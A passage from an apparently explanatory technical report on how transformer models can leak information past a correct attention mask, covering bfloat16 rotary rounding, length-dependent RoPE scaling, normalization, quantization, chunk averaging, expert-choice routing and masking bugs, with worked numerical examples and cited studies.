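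Many models store these numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. In bfloat16, 0.8660 rounds to 0.8672. The first dot product is still 0.5, because the rounded number is multiplied by the query's zero. The second becomes about $0.752 - 0.25 = 0.502$, even if the computer does the multiplication and subtraction exactly.

### How large the error is in a trained model

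In *When Precision Meets Position*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their program rotated the queries and keys in float32, then converted them to the less precise bfloat16 because the fast attention kernel required that format.

The experiment compared two runs of each of 50 texts, all 4,096 tokens long. Position numbers always started at 16 in one run, while in the other the start varied from 0 to 2,000. The effect of the shift was measured by summing the absolute differences in attention weights over all layers and heads, adjusted for the number of queries that can read each key. In float32 the effect disappeared, but in bfloat16 the attention weights clearly changed. The bfloat16 effect was much smaller in a model with random weights, so training had made the problem worse.

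Most of the difference came from attention to the first token. When Wang and colleagues left that token out, the attention weights on the others hardly depended on the shift. In texts of 64 to 8,192 tokens, they also found that the first token's raw scores differed more in longer texts. They suggest a link to attention sinks, tokens at the start of a text that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning, but they did not test this explanation.

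In a packed sequence with a document mask, this error depends on the number of tokens before a document, not their content. Replacing the earlier document with another of the same length doesn't change any position ids, so the shift error in the later document reveals nothing about the earlier document's content. However, the later document's outputs are not exactly what they would be if it were processed alone. Restarting the position ids for each document removes the shift and this source of error.

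### Restarted numbers and a shared first token

Wang and colleagues tested whether the error affects what a model learns by training the same 7-billion-parameter model to handle longer texts, with position ids that either ran through the whole sequence or restarted for each document. In exact arithmetic, the two versions would give identical results. They also tested AnchorAttention, a new design in which all the documents share one first token. The table gives scores on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding a fact in a long text, after training on sequences of about 128,000 tokens. Each column is a test text length, in thousands of tokens.

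| Training method | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal mask only | 62.75 | 70.56 | 71.38 | 81.65 | 83.61 | 88.85 |
| Document mask, running numbers | 64.31 | 70.87 | 72.07 | 82.60 | 84.11 | 88.98 |
| Document mask, restarted numbers | 65.75 | 73.34 | 73.30 | 82.82 | 84.43 | 90.01 |
| AnchorAttention | 66.15 | 77.69 | 74.28 | 83.67 | 86.41 | 90.60 |

Restarting the position numbers improved all six scores here, and 14 of 17 when two other training sets are included, but 12 of those 14 improvements were smaller than 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues found that RULER scores fluctuate during training, and they appear to have trained only one model for each setting. The results are consistent with harm from rounding but are not strong evidence for it.

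AnchorAttention keeps the documents separate but lets tokens in every document attend to the marker token at the start of the sequence. The position ids continue from one document to the next without restarting. Training took less than half as long as with an ordinary causal mask, because tokens did not attend to other documents. In a larger comparison, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 51.49 at the longest length with AnchorAttention and 34.02 with an ordinary causal mask. The comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the shared token and how much from separating the documents.

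The shared token does not carry information between documents. It comes first and can attend only to itself, so the mask is transitive and no document's content can enter the shared token's vector. But with AnchorAttention, packed and separate documents are no longer guaranteed to give the same outputs, even in exact arithmetic. If a document begins just after position $a$, its $t$-th token is at position $a+t$, which is also its distance from the shared token at position 0. The $a$ does not cancel, so the outputs depend on how many tokens come before the document.

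Wang and colleagues want these long distances. With an ordinary document mask, a token attends no further back than the start of its own document, so short documents don't train the model on large rotation angles. The shared marker lets a short document provide that training when it appears late in the sequence.

### Padding effects that remain after renumbering

Even with correct position ids, a padded run does not exactly match an unpadded one in bfloat16. In *Bug Report*, the developer atbolsh tested this on a 12-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma 4 family, computing the position ids from the padding mask as above. For text prompts, left padding changed the logits, the model's raw scores for each possible next token, by at most 0.5 to 0.66. The real tokens had the same position ids in both runs, so a shift in position could not explain the difference. A computer may add numbers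 in a different order when the array size changes, which is enough to produce small differences.

A prompt with an image showed a much larger effect. With seven padding tokens, the largest change was 40, compared with about 0.4 to 0.7 at the other 12 amounts of padding that atbolsh tried. The most likely next token also became a special marker for audio, although the prompt contained no audio. The seven tokens lengthened the prompt from 282 tokens to 289. After further tests, atbolsh found that the failure occurred only when the padded length was one more than a multiple of 32, as 289 is. Google staff reproduced the problem but had not given a cause. The pattern suggests an error in how the program arranges the data, since ordinary rounding is unlikely to produce such a jump at one length.

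### Rotary frequencies that depend on text length

Some models choose their position encoding according to the length of the whole text. Later tokens, even though a causal mask hides them, can then affect earlier outputs by making the text longer.

The usual reason for changing the rotary frequencies is to extend a model to texts longer than any in its training data. At those lengths, rotary encoding produces angles that did not occur in training, and lower frequencies keep the angles closer to the training range. Hugging Face lists six types of rotary encoding in its library, and two of them, "dynamic" and "longrope", choose the frequencies from the current length. A model can use different types in different layers, and one layer with a length-dependent type is enough to break prefix invariance between texts of different lengths.

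*A Potential Rotation Inconsistency of Dynamic Scaled RoPE*, a blog post about the dynamic type, gives its formula. For queries and keys with $d$ entries, the frequency of pair number $r$, counting from 0, is

$$\theta_r = \left(10{,}000 \cdot \lambda^{d/(d-2)}\right)^{-2r/d}$$

In the simplest setting, $\lambda$ is 1 for texts of up to $n_0$ tokens, the longest training length, and $n/n_0$ for a longer text of $n$ tokens. The first pair's frequency is always 1, and the last pair's is divided by exactly $\lambda$.

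A head with $d = 4$ has two pairs. If $n_0$ is 2,048, the second pair has a frequency of 0.01 radians per position in a text of 2,048 tokens. If the query at position 150 and the key at position 50 have arrows of length 1 in this pair that point the same way before turning, the angle between them after turning is 1 radian, because they are 100 positions apart. The pair then adds $\cos 1 \approx 0.540$ to the dot product. If another 2,048 tokens follow, $\lambda$ becomes 2, the frequency falls to 0.005, and the pair adds $\cos 0.5 \approx 0.878$. The vector at position 150 can therefore change, although that position reads none of the new tokens.

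Two continuations of equal length produce the same change, so a test that only replaces later tokens with others would miss it, but removing those tokens could reveal it.

### Cached keys with the wrong rotation

Length-dependent frequencies also cause trouble for the KV cache. A program normally rotates a key once and stores the result. If it stored the key at position $j$ with frequency $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and now computes a query at position $i$ with $\theta_{\text{new}}$, the angle from turning is

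$$i\theta_{\text{new}} - j\theta_{\text{old}}$$

This is no longer a multiple of $i-j$, so the score does not depend only on distance. In *Issue with DynamicYaRN and Key-Value Cache Reuse in vLLM*, a user made a similar complaint about another length-dependent encoding used with vLLM, a program for running language models on servers.

The blog post measured the effect on the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model, which was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. With one set of frequencies for all queries and keys, perplexity was 4.29 at 2,800 tokens and 4.93 at 8,000. With the mixture that builds up in a cache, it was 10.20 at 2,800 tokens and 7.71 at 8,000. The usual way of measuring perplexity doesn't detect this difference because it processes the whole text in one pass with one set of frequencies. The test used a single dataset with few samples, and the post's author had found no practical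 task that improved much with consistent rotation.

The post's remedy is to store the keys before rotation and rotate all of them again at every step. The rotation takes longer as the text grows, from about 24 milliseconds at 128 tokens to 408 milliseconds at 1,008 in the post's measurements.

### A switch between two sets of frequencies

The "longrope" type, used in Microsoft's Phi-3 models, has one set of frequencies for short texts and another for long texts. In *`long_factor` is never used?*, a discussion of code that switches between the two sets, a user noticed that an input of 5,000 tokens uses the long set even for the first 4,096 tokens. The code finds the highest position id and applies one set to the whole input. When a text grows from 4,096 to 4,097 tokens, all the frequencies can change at once, but the cached keys still have the old rotation.

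The switch can also let one prompt in a batch affect another. *patches model rope utils*, a documentation page that quotes the Transformers code, shows that the program takes the maximum over all position ids in the call. If one prompt in a batch has 5,000 tokens and another has 100, the short prompt also gets the long set. Its output can then differ from what it would produce alone, even though neither prompt's tokens can attend to the other's.

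vLLM avoids the switch by choosing in advance. According to vLLM's *phi3 long rope scaled rope*, the program always uses the long set if the server's maximum text length is above the original limit, so that the cache stays valid when a text crosses the limit. Its code for the dynamic type, vLLM's *dynamic ntk scaling rope*, also appears to prepare one set of rotations from the maximum length. Later tokens then no longer affect the frequencies. The server's setting does, however, so the same prompt may get different outputs on two servers with different maximum lengths.

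### Scaling attention by the logarithm of length

The same problem arises if a model multiplies its attention scores by a number that grows with the length of the text. This multiplier is meant to keep attention focused, since softmax tends to spread the weights more thinly over more keys. One choice is $\log n / \log n_0$, where $n$ is the length of the text and $n_0$ is a reference length.

The three-token example from the beginning had scores of 2 and 1 at position 2 and values of 10 and 20. Suppose these tokens begin a text of 1,000 tokens, and $n_0$ is also 1,000. The multiplier is 1, the weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and the output is 12.69. If the text grows to a million tokens, the multiplier is 2, the scores become 4 and 2, and the weights become 0.881 and 0.119. The output changes to 11.19, even though none of the added tokens entered the attention sum at position 2.

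### A rule for each position

Prefix invariance is restored if every quantity used at position $i$ depends only on $i$ and the tokens up to it. For the logarithm, this means replacing $n$ with the number of tokens that position $i$ can attend to, which is $i$ under a causal mask. The multiplier at position 2 then stays the same however long the text becomes. This change adds almost no computation, because the program can multiply each query by its own number and leave the keys unchanged.

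With rotary encoding, the query at position $i$ would use the frequency $\theta(i)$ that belongs to a text of length $i$, both for itself and for every key it reads. Each pair of arrows would then contribute

$$|q||k| \cos\big(\phi_q - \phi_k + (i-j)\,\theta(i)\big)$$

This term does not depend on tokens after $i$. A program that stores unrotated keys and generates one token at a time follows this rule, because the text has length $i$ when the program computes position $i$. It breaks the rule if it processes the prompt in one pass and uses the full prompt length for every position.

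Following the rule in a single pass takes about $n^2/2$ key rotations per head for a text of $n$ tokens, instead of $n$, because the key at position $j$ must be rotated by $j\theta(i)$, which differs from query to query. With only two sets of frequencies, two rotated copies of each key are enough. Queries up to position 4,096 would use the copy with the short set, and later queries would use the copy with the long set.

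## Which other layers can carry information past a correct mask?

The theorem assumes that every operation outside attention is position-wise, but many models contain layers that carry information between positions, where the attention mask has no effect. Some normalize over several positions or average over chunks of text, and others pass information along the sequence by convolution or recurrence. In some layers, tokens compete for a limited number of places.

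The calculation can still include such a layer. Its matrix has a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ if the layer's result at position $i$ uses anything from position $j$. This matrix goes into the product in layer order with the attention matrices, and the earlier proof still works. A layer that normalizes over the whole text has a matrix of all ones, so a single such layer connects every token to every output, even if all the attention layers are causal.

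### Normalization over one token or over many

Layer normalization uses the mean and spread of the numbers in one token's vector. If $x_{i,c}$ is the $c$-th of $d$ numbers at position $i$, then

$$\mu_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} x_{i,c}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{c=1}^{d} (x_{i,c}-\mu_i)^2, \qquad \text{LayerNorm}(x_i)_c = \gamma_c\,\frac{x_{i,c}-\mu_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\epsilon}}+\beta_c$$

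The numbers $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are learned, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Many current language models use RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x_i)_c = \gamma_c\,\frac{x_{i,c}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_{i,k}^2+\epsilon}}$$

Both formulas contain only numbers from position $i$, so both operations are position-wise. Other kinds of normalization take their statistics from several positions.

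| Normalization | Numbers that share one set of statistics | Influence it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Layer, RMS | All features of one token | None between tokens |
| Instance | One feature at every position of one text | Any token on any other in the same text |
| Global | All features at every position of one text | Any token on any other in the same text |
| Batch | One feature at every position of every text in the batch | Also one text on another |

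Batch normalization can usually carry information past a mask only during training. Afterwards, most programs replace the batch statistics with fixed averages stored during training, so the layer processes each position separately.

To see the leak, suppose three positions hold the numbers 1, 3 and 5, and a layer subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The table compares statistics computed over the whole text with those computed only up to each position.

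| Third number | Statistics from | Output at 1 | Output at 2 | Output at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | whole text | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| 11 | whole text | −0.93 | −0.46 | 1.39 |
| 5 | text so far | 0 | 1 | 1.22 |
| 11 | text so far | 0 | 1 | 1.39 |

With whole-text statistics, position 2 can even compute the third number. It can attend to positions 1 and 2, where the residual connection preserves the original values, 1 and 3. The normalized values differ by 0.463 and the original ones by 2, so the standard deviation is about 4.32. Since 3 became −0.463, the mean must be 5. The three numbers therefore add up to 15, so the third is 11.

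In a longer text, one such layer reveals only the mean and spread of the later numbers. Similarly, *On Data Sampling Strategies for Training Neural Network Speech Separation Models* (2023) states that Conv-TasNet, a network that separates the voices in a recording, processes no global information except the overall energy of the signal. But a deep network normalizes learned features, and their averages could reveal more than loudness, for example whether a certain sound occurs later.

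### Normalizing with the past only

Conv-TasNet can also use a causal form of normalization. It processes sound as short frames, which play the role of tokens. Global layer normalization computes its statistics over all features and frames, so *On TasNet for Low-Latency Single-Speaker Speech Enhancement* (2021) classifies the version that uses it as non-causal. Cumulative layer normalization uses only the frames up to the current one. With this and causal convolutions, the network can process live sound with a delay of about a millisecond in most of the experiments.

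*Assessing the Generalization Gap of Learning-Based Speech Enhancement Systems* (2023) chose the non-causal version of Conv-TasNet because it had the best results in the original Conv-TasNet study. Because this version is non-causal, its scores are weak evidence of how well the network would work on live sound.

*DFSNet* (2023), which describes a network for cleaning up speech from several microphones, connects ordinary and cumulative normalization in one formula. At frame $k$, the mean covers the $N$ features of the last $R_k$ frames:

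$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{N R_k}\sum_{t=1}^{R_k}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_{k-t+1,\,n}, \qquad R_k = \min(k, R)$$

The variance covers the same numbers. If the window $R$ is 1, this is layer normalization, and if $R$ is at least the length of the recording, it is cumulative normalization. A window in between adapts faster than cumulative normalization when the sound changes. The normalization has the same matrix of zeros and ones as sliding-window attention, so a later frame never affects an earlier one. In a packed sequence, however, the statistics would have to restart with each document.

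Models that forecast time series, such as electricity use, face the same problem because they normalize inputs that differ greatly in scale. They often divide a series into patches, short runs of consecutive measurements, and treat each patch as a token. *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?* (2026) points out that the mean and variance change whenever a new patch arrives. If the program applies the new statistics to the whole series, the normalized values of all the old patches change too, so any cached keys and values are out of date.

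*Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a causal solution. For patches of $P$ measurements, the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ cover everything up to the end of patch $i$, and

$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t-\mu_i}{\sigma_i} \quad \text{for } (i-1)P < t \le iP$$

The first measurement in a patch is therefore normalized using later measurements from the same patch. This does no harm, because the whole patch is one token and the model predicts it from earlier patches. The same statistics convert the prediction for patch $i+1$ back to the original scale. Toto, the forecasting model in *This Time is Different* (2025), also uses what the paper calls causal patch-based instance normalization, with patches of 64 measurements.

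A simpler solution is to take the statistics from a fixed first part of each series, such as the first 80%. *Tiny-TSM* (2025) argues that the model then loses the training signal from predictions throughout the series. Its own method uses running statistics, but with these the same measurement can have different normalized values at different times, so the method also gives the model a description of how the statistics changed at each step.

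The effect of this leak on accuracy is less clear. *tsGT* (2024) describes a forecasting model whose training data are scaled by a mean that includes the values to predict. In a test on electricity data, a causal version did not improve the forecasts, and the only significant difference, on one error measure, favored the non-causal version. The mean of a long series may reveal too little about any one value for the model to use, but it still carries information past the mask.

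Padding can also enter the normalization statistics, even if no real token attends to it. *A Conformer Based Acoustic Model for Robust Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) avoids this by normalizing each utterance separately. The recognizer also resets the padding positions to zero after every linear layer, because the layer's bias would otherwise make them nonzero.

### Quantization with a shared scale

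Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, can carry information past a correct mask in a similar way. A common 8-bit method divides every number by a scale and rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127. The scale is the largest absolute value divided by 127.

Suppose several tokens share a scale and their largest value is 1.27. The scale is 0.01, so the program stores a value of 0.34 at an early position as 34 and reads it back as 0.34. If a later token with a value of 12.7 joins them, the scale becomes 0.1, and the program stores the early value as 3 and reads it back as 0.3. The later token's content has changed the earlier vector, as in global normalization, but through a maximum instead of a mean.

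The leak disappears if each token has its own scale or if the developers fix the scale before the model runs. When groups of neighboring tokens share a scale, a later token can affect earlier ones in its group, so prefix invariance holds only for prefixes that end where a group ends.

### Averages over chunks of text

Some models shorten a text by averaging the vectors in each chunk. *Attention is just another name for coupling?* (Gao, 2026) describes a language model whose fast path is an ordinary causal transformer. A slow path averages each chunk of $P$ vectors, runs further transformer layers on the averages, and adds the results back to the fast path.

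If a chunk holds the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, its average is 3. Changing the last number to 10 raises the average to 4. The first token in the chunk must therefore not receive this average, because the average depends on the three tokens after it.

Gao's solution is to give each token the result for the previous chunk. With positions and chunks numbered from 0, and $\tilde{y}_k$ as the slow path's result for chunk $k$, the token at position $t$ receives

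$$y_{\text{up}}(t) = \begin{cases} \tilde{y}_{\lfloor t/P \rfloor - 1} & \text{if } t \ge P \\ 0 & \text{if } t < P \end{cases}$$

With chunks of four tokens, positions 4 to 7 receive the result for tokens 0 to 3, and positions 0 to 3 receive nothing. Position 7 gets no information from tokens 4 to 6 through the slow path, but it can still get it through ordinary attention on the fast path.

Proposition 21 of the paper states that changing the token at position $t$ affects no output before $t$. The proof goes through the network step by step. The fast layers are causal, each average depends only on its own chunk, and the slow layers apply a causal mask to the chunks. The chunk that position $t$ receives ends at $t - (t \bmod P) - 1$, which is always before $t$, and the final addition is position-wise.

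This proof requires the causal mask on the slow path, although Gao elsewhere describes that path as full attention over the chunks. If chunk 0 could read chunk 1, its result would contain information about tokens 4 to 7. Those same tokens receive the result, so delaying it by one chunk would not be enough to stop later tokens from influencing earlier ones.

A test of such a model can easily miss a leak, because a learned gate controls how much the slow path adds. The gate starts at zero, so at first even a faulty slow path has no effect on the output. In Gao's short training runs the gate stayed closed, so Gao repeated the test with the gate forced wide open. Changing the last token still altered the earlier outputs by less than 0.0001, which is within the numerical precision of the test.

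### Two leaks in HubRouter

*HubRouter* (Basu, 2026) replaces attention layers with a small set of learned vectors called hubs. In the version for generating text, the hubs gather information from a chunk of $C$ tokens, and then each token in that chunk reads the hubs. Basu acknowledges that a token can therefore receive information from later tokens in its own chunk. A chunk size of 1 removes this leak, and so would letting each token read the hubs as they were after the previous chunk.

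Basu found a second leak during an adversarial review of the work. The layer selects a few tokens, adds the token to the right of each, and lets all of them attend to one another. The original program had no causal mask at this step, so a selected token could attend to the next token, which the model had to predict at that position.

| Model | Perplexity with the leak | Perplexity after the fix |
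|---|---|---|
| HubRouter, chunks of 1 | 207.9 | 211.5 |
| HubRouter, chunks of 64 | 204.4 | 211.9 |
| Comparison model with attention | no leak | 208.5 |

The leak had made HubRouter look slightly better than the comparison model, when it was about 3 points worse. It had also made larger chunks look useful. After the fix, perplexity was between 211.5 and 212.8 for every chunk size, so the acknowledged leak within chunks gave no measurable advantage. But these models had at most about 20 million parameters and trained only briefly, and a larger model might learn to use the leak within chunks.

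Basu does not explain how the program selects tokens without comparing them with later ones. If tokens compete across the whole text, a later token can still displace an earlier one.

### Convolutions and recurrent layers

A convolution combines each position with a fixed number of neighbors. A recurrent layer reads the text from left to right and carries a summary of it, called the state, from one position to the next. If the convolution uses only earlier neighbors, neither layer lets a later token affect an earlier output, so prefix invariance still holds. But a document mask applies only to attention, so it does not stop these layers from carrying information between packed documents.

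The example of "Birds sing" and "Snow fell overnight" shows what happens. The values at the five words are again 10, 20, 3, 9 and 6. Suppose a convolution adds the value at a position to the two before it and divides by three, counting missing values as zero. A recurrent layer halves its state at each step and adds the new value:

$$h_i = a_i h_{i-1} + v_i, \qquad a_i = 0.5$$

| | Birds | sing | Snow | fell | overnight |
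|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, boundary ignored | 3.33 | 10 | 11 | 10.67 | 6 |
| Convolution, boundary respected | 3.33 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Recurrence, no reset | 10 | 25 | 15.5 | 16.75 | 14.375 |
| Recurrence, reset | 10 | 25 | 3 | 10.5 | 11.25 |

A boundary-aware convolution treats values from another document as zero. A state reset sets $a_i$ to 0 at the first word of each document, which erases the old state. With both changes, "Snow fell overnight" gets the same results as it would alone.

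Like sliding-window attention, a convolution of width $w$ reaches $w-1$ positions further with each layer. A recurrent layer has no such limit. In the table, "Birds sing" still contributes 3.125 to the result at "overnight". This contribution halves with each additional word but never becomes zero in exact arithmetic. In a real model, the factor $a_i$ usually depends on learned weights, and a factor close to 1 preserves the old state over many tokens.

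A single recurrent layer without resets connects all the documents in a sequence, just as one layer of unrestricted causal attention does. This matters for hybrid models such as Jamba, which combines attention with Mamba layers. A Mamba layer contains both a short convolution and a recurrence, so packed training needs to stop the convolution from crossing document boundaries and reset the recurrence at each boundary in every Mamba layer.

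A correct design can still be implemented incorrectly. Many programs compute the recurrence in chunks for speed, passing the state from one chunk to the next, and the hybrid models Zamba2 and Nemotron-H have had bugs at chunk boundaries. Some libraries also ignore document boundaries without warning.

### Experts that choose their tokens

Many large language models replace the feed-forward network with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller networks of which only a few process each token. A router gives every token a score for each expert. In token-choice routing, each token goes to its highest-scoring experts, such as the top two of 16. This choice depends only on the token's own vector, so the layer is position-wise. However, some experts may receive far more tokens than others, which leaves part of the hardware idle.

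Expert-choice routing solves this by giving every expert a fixed number of places, which go to the tokens with the highest scores for that expert. Suppose an expert has two places and three tokens have scores of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, in that order. The expert processes the first two. If a token with a score of 0.5 replaces the third, the expert processes the first and third instead. The second token's vector then loses the expert's contribution because of a later token, even though the attention mask is correct.

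The model can learn to use this information in training but does not have it when generating text. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) calls this a mismatch between training and use.

### How much information expert choice can leak

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the assignments could carry. Let $T$ tokens compete for places with $N$ experts, and let each token have $K$ experts on average. Each expert then chooses $KT/N$ of the $T$ tokens. The base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices gives the information in bits. Adding this up over the experts and dividing by the number of tokens gives, with $R = K/N$,

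$$I = \frac{N}{T}\log_2\binom{T}{KT/N} > K \log_2\frac{1-R}{R}$$

For 2 of 16 experts, $R$ is 0.125 and the right-hand side is $2\log_2 7 \approx 5.6$ bits per token. Nine layers give more than 50 bits per token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits, so in principle the assignments could reveal the next token at every position.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the leak in a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. They varied the number of tokens that competed with one another from 8,192 (four training sequences) down to 512 (a quarter of a sequence). With 512 tokens, the training loss fell abnormally, by about 10%. Competing in a smaller group makes a leak from nearby tokens easier to use, but should not otherwise make a model better at predicting text. When they shuffled the tokens before grouping them, so that a token no longer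 competed mainly with its neighbors, the drop largely disappeared.

The 50-bit figure assumes that the assignments can form any pattern. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation*, show that the precision of the scores sets a much lower limit. They begin with a definition of future information leakage. Let $r_1, \dots, r_N$ be the scores of $N$ tokens for one expert, and let $z_t$ be 1 if the expert processes token $t$ and 0 otherwise. Imagine a program that has to decide about each token as it arrives. It may use the scores so far and one piece of advice, $A$, which someone has computed from all the scores. The advice is sufficient if there are functions $g_t$ such that

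$$z_t = g_t(r_1, \dots, r_t, A) \quad \text{for every } t \text{ and every sequence of scores.}$$

The leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of different values that sufficient advice can take. Token-choice routing needs no advice, so its leakage is zero. In the example with two places, the decision about the second token depends on whether the third will have a higher score, so the program needs at least one bit of advice.

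The expert's cutoff is the lowest score that still gets a place. If no scores tie at the cutoff, it and a token's own score determine whether that token gets a place. A program that stores the cutoff in 16 bits therefore leaks at most 16 bits per expert and layer, however many tokens compete. With unlimited precision, the cutoff's digits could encode every decision in advance, and Sun and colleagues prove that the larger figure would then be correct.

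For 16 experts and nine layers, the limit is $16 \times 9 \times 16 = 2{,}304$ bits, or 0.28 bits per token if 8,192 tokens compete and 4.5 bits if 512 do. A perplexity of 9.5, like that of the smaller model in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, corresponds to about 3.2 bits of uncertainty per token on average. So 4.5 bits per token could help prediction a lot, and 0.28 bits much less. This fits the abnormal drop at 512 tokens, although the model in that experiment may have had a different number of experts and layers.

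Larger groups also reduced the mismatch in experiments by Sun and colleagues, who trained models with expert choice and evaluated them with a causal rule. With groups of about 2,000 tokens, the loss was 2.874 in training and 2.910 in evaluation. With groups of about 512,000 tokens, it was 2.840 in training and 2.843 in evaluation. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to cutoffs that fluctuate more in small groups, so it does not measure the leak.

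### Full experts and skipped layers

Token-choice routing can also leak information if each expert has a maximum capacity. When too many tokens choose the same expert, some are dropped. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) notes that which tokens are dropped depends on the implementation, and that earlier tokens often have priority.

If the program assigns places in text order, a later token cannot take an earlier one's place. But documents in the same sequence still compete for places, and so do sequences in the same batch, whatever the attention mask allows. If the program gives priority to tokens with high scores instead, later tokens can displace earlier ones, as in expert-choice routing.

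An expert's capacity often depends on the number of tokens. Suppose there are four experts, each with room for a quarter of the tokens. In a text of eight tokens, each expert has two places, so the third token to choose a given expert gets no place. If the text grows to 16 tokens, each expert has four places and the same token gets one. Even though earlier tokens have priority, the token's output can change because the text is longer, which is shape influence.

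Mixture-of-depths models save computation by sending only the highest-scoring tokens through attention and the feed-forward network in some layers. The other tokens skip both. In one good configuration, these layers processed 256 of 2,048 tokens. Other tokens can't attend to a skipped token in that layer, so one later token with a high score can displace an earlier one and change the outputs at many earlier positions.

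Raposo and colleagues tested two ways to replace the competition during generation. One adds a loss that trains the router to score selected tokens above 0.5 and the rest below it, which made the main training objective worse by 0.2% to 0.3%. The other uses a small extra network to predict from a token's own vector whether it would win a place. Its predictions soon reached 99% accuracy, which still means about 20 wrong decisions per layer in a text of 2,048 tokens. Both methods make generation causal, but training still uses the competition.

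### Routing without looking ahead

The most direct repair is to keep token-choice routing and balance the experts another way. Wang and colleagues assign each expert a number and add it to every token's score for that expert when choosing experts. After each training batch, they lower the number if the expert received too many tokens and raise it if the expert received too few. The numbers depend only on earlier batches, so they are constants during a run, like the weights. Adjusting them to the current text would bring the leak back. A balancing term in the training loss is also safe, because it affects outputs only through the weights.

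Sun and colleagues keep the main advantage of expert choice, that some tokens can use more experts than others. Each expert processes every token whose score exceeds its threshold, so tokens no longer compete. After each batch, the threshold moves 0.1% of the way toward the cutoff that expert choice would have used. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the loss was 2.620, compared with 2.621 for expert choice over large groups and 2.687 for token choice. Causal routing therefore did not measurably increase the loss in this comparison.

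Some competition remained in training. The first 4,000 steps used ordinary expert choice while the thresholds settled. Later steps kept capacity limits to avoid running out of memory, but experts rarely reached them, and the limits do not apply when the finished model runs.

Kilian and colleagues add null experts, which do nothing, to token choice so that the amount of computation can vary between tokens. With 64 real experts and 64 null ones, a token that chooses eight gets about four real experts on average. The number can range from zero to eight, and each token's choice still depends only on its own vector.

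*Lory* (Zhong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea as Gao's chunk repair to routing. The model merges its experts into one network for each segment of 256 tokens, in proportions that depend on the average vector of the previous segment. The first segment has no predecessor, so its own average sets the proportions. To prevent a leak, *Lory* stops the training signal from passing through this routing decision, so the router cannot learn to use later tokens in the first segment. The structural guarantee still fails for that segment, because changing one of those tokens can change the proportions and therefore the outputs before it.

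In some designs, no attention mask can stop the routing from leaking information about later tokens. The model in *Efficient Language Modeling with Sparse all-MLP* (Yu, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) sends different features to different experts, with each feature taken from all the tokens at once. A learned routing decision for a feature would therefore depend on later tokens. The paper tests two ways to avoid this. One assigns features by a fixed rule. The other uses the first 20% of the text to determine the routing and predicts only the remaining 80%.

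Another option is to have tokens compete only with tokens from other sequences at each generation step. This preserves causality within each sequence but makes its output depend on the rest of the batch. Sun and colleagues note that this raises privacy concerns when users share a batch, because the competition can expose one user's text to another.

### Choosing keys before or after applying the mask

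Attention layers that save time by using only the keys with the highest scores can have the same problem, depending on whether the program applies the mask before or after choosing the keys.

In the three-token example from the beginning, the query at position 2 had scores of 2, 1 and 3, and the values were 10, 20 and 50. Suppose the program keeps the two keys with the highest scores and then applies the causal mask. It keeps keys 3 and 1, and the mask removes key 3, so the output is 10. If a different third token has a score of 0, the program keeps keys 1 and 2, and the output is 12.69. The third token has changed the output even though its attention weight is zero in both cases. If the program applies the mask first, it always keeps keys 1 and 2, and the output is 12.69 whatever the third token is.

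Some programs choose whole blocks of keys by comparing the query with an average for each block. Applying the mask to whole blocks is not enough, because the average for the query's own block may include later tokens. One safe rule is to choose only among completed earlier blocks and always include the query's own block, with a causal mask inside it.

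## Which programming mistakes break a mask without any error message?

An attention program accepts any mask with the right shape and data type. If the mask's values are wrong, or the mask never reaches the attention computation, the model still runs and its output may look reasonable. These mistakes come from errors in the masking arithmetic, mismatches between two programs' conventions, or software that drops the mask before attention is computed.

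### Masking at the wrong step

In the earlier three-token example, the query at position 2 has scores of 2, 1 and 3, and the values are 10, 20 and 50. Position 2 must not attend to position 3, so replacing the third token should not change the output at position 2. The table shows that output before and after the third token's score changes from 3 to 30 and its value from 50 to 80.

| What the program does | Original third token | Replacement |
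|---|---|---|
| Adds −∞ to the third score | 12.69 | 12.69 |
| Sets the third weight to 0 after softmax | 4.25 | almost 0 |
| Multiplies the third score by 0 | 16.05 | 18.75 |
| Adds 1 to the allowed scores and 0 to the third | 28.45 | almost 80 |
| Adds −10 to the third score | 12.69 | almost 80 |

Setting the third token's weight to zero after softmax removes its value from the output, but its score is still in the denominator and shrinks the other weights. The mistake can be detected because the row's weights no longer add up to 1. In this example, they add up to 0.335. Dividing them by their sum would restore the correct weights in exact arithmetic, but not always on a computer. If the forbidden score were 200, both allowed weights would round to zero in 32-bit numbers, and the division would be zero by zero. The reliable fix is to mask the scores before softmax.

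Multiplying a score by zero does not remove it either. Since $e^0 = 1$, the third token still gets a weight of 0.09. An issue in Red Hat's tracker corrects a formula that multiplied the scores by the mask instead of adding it.

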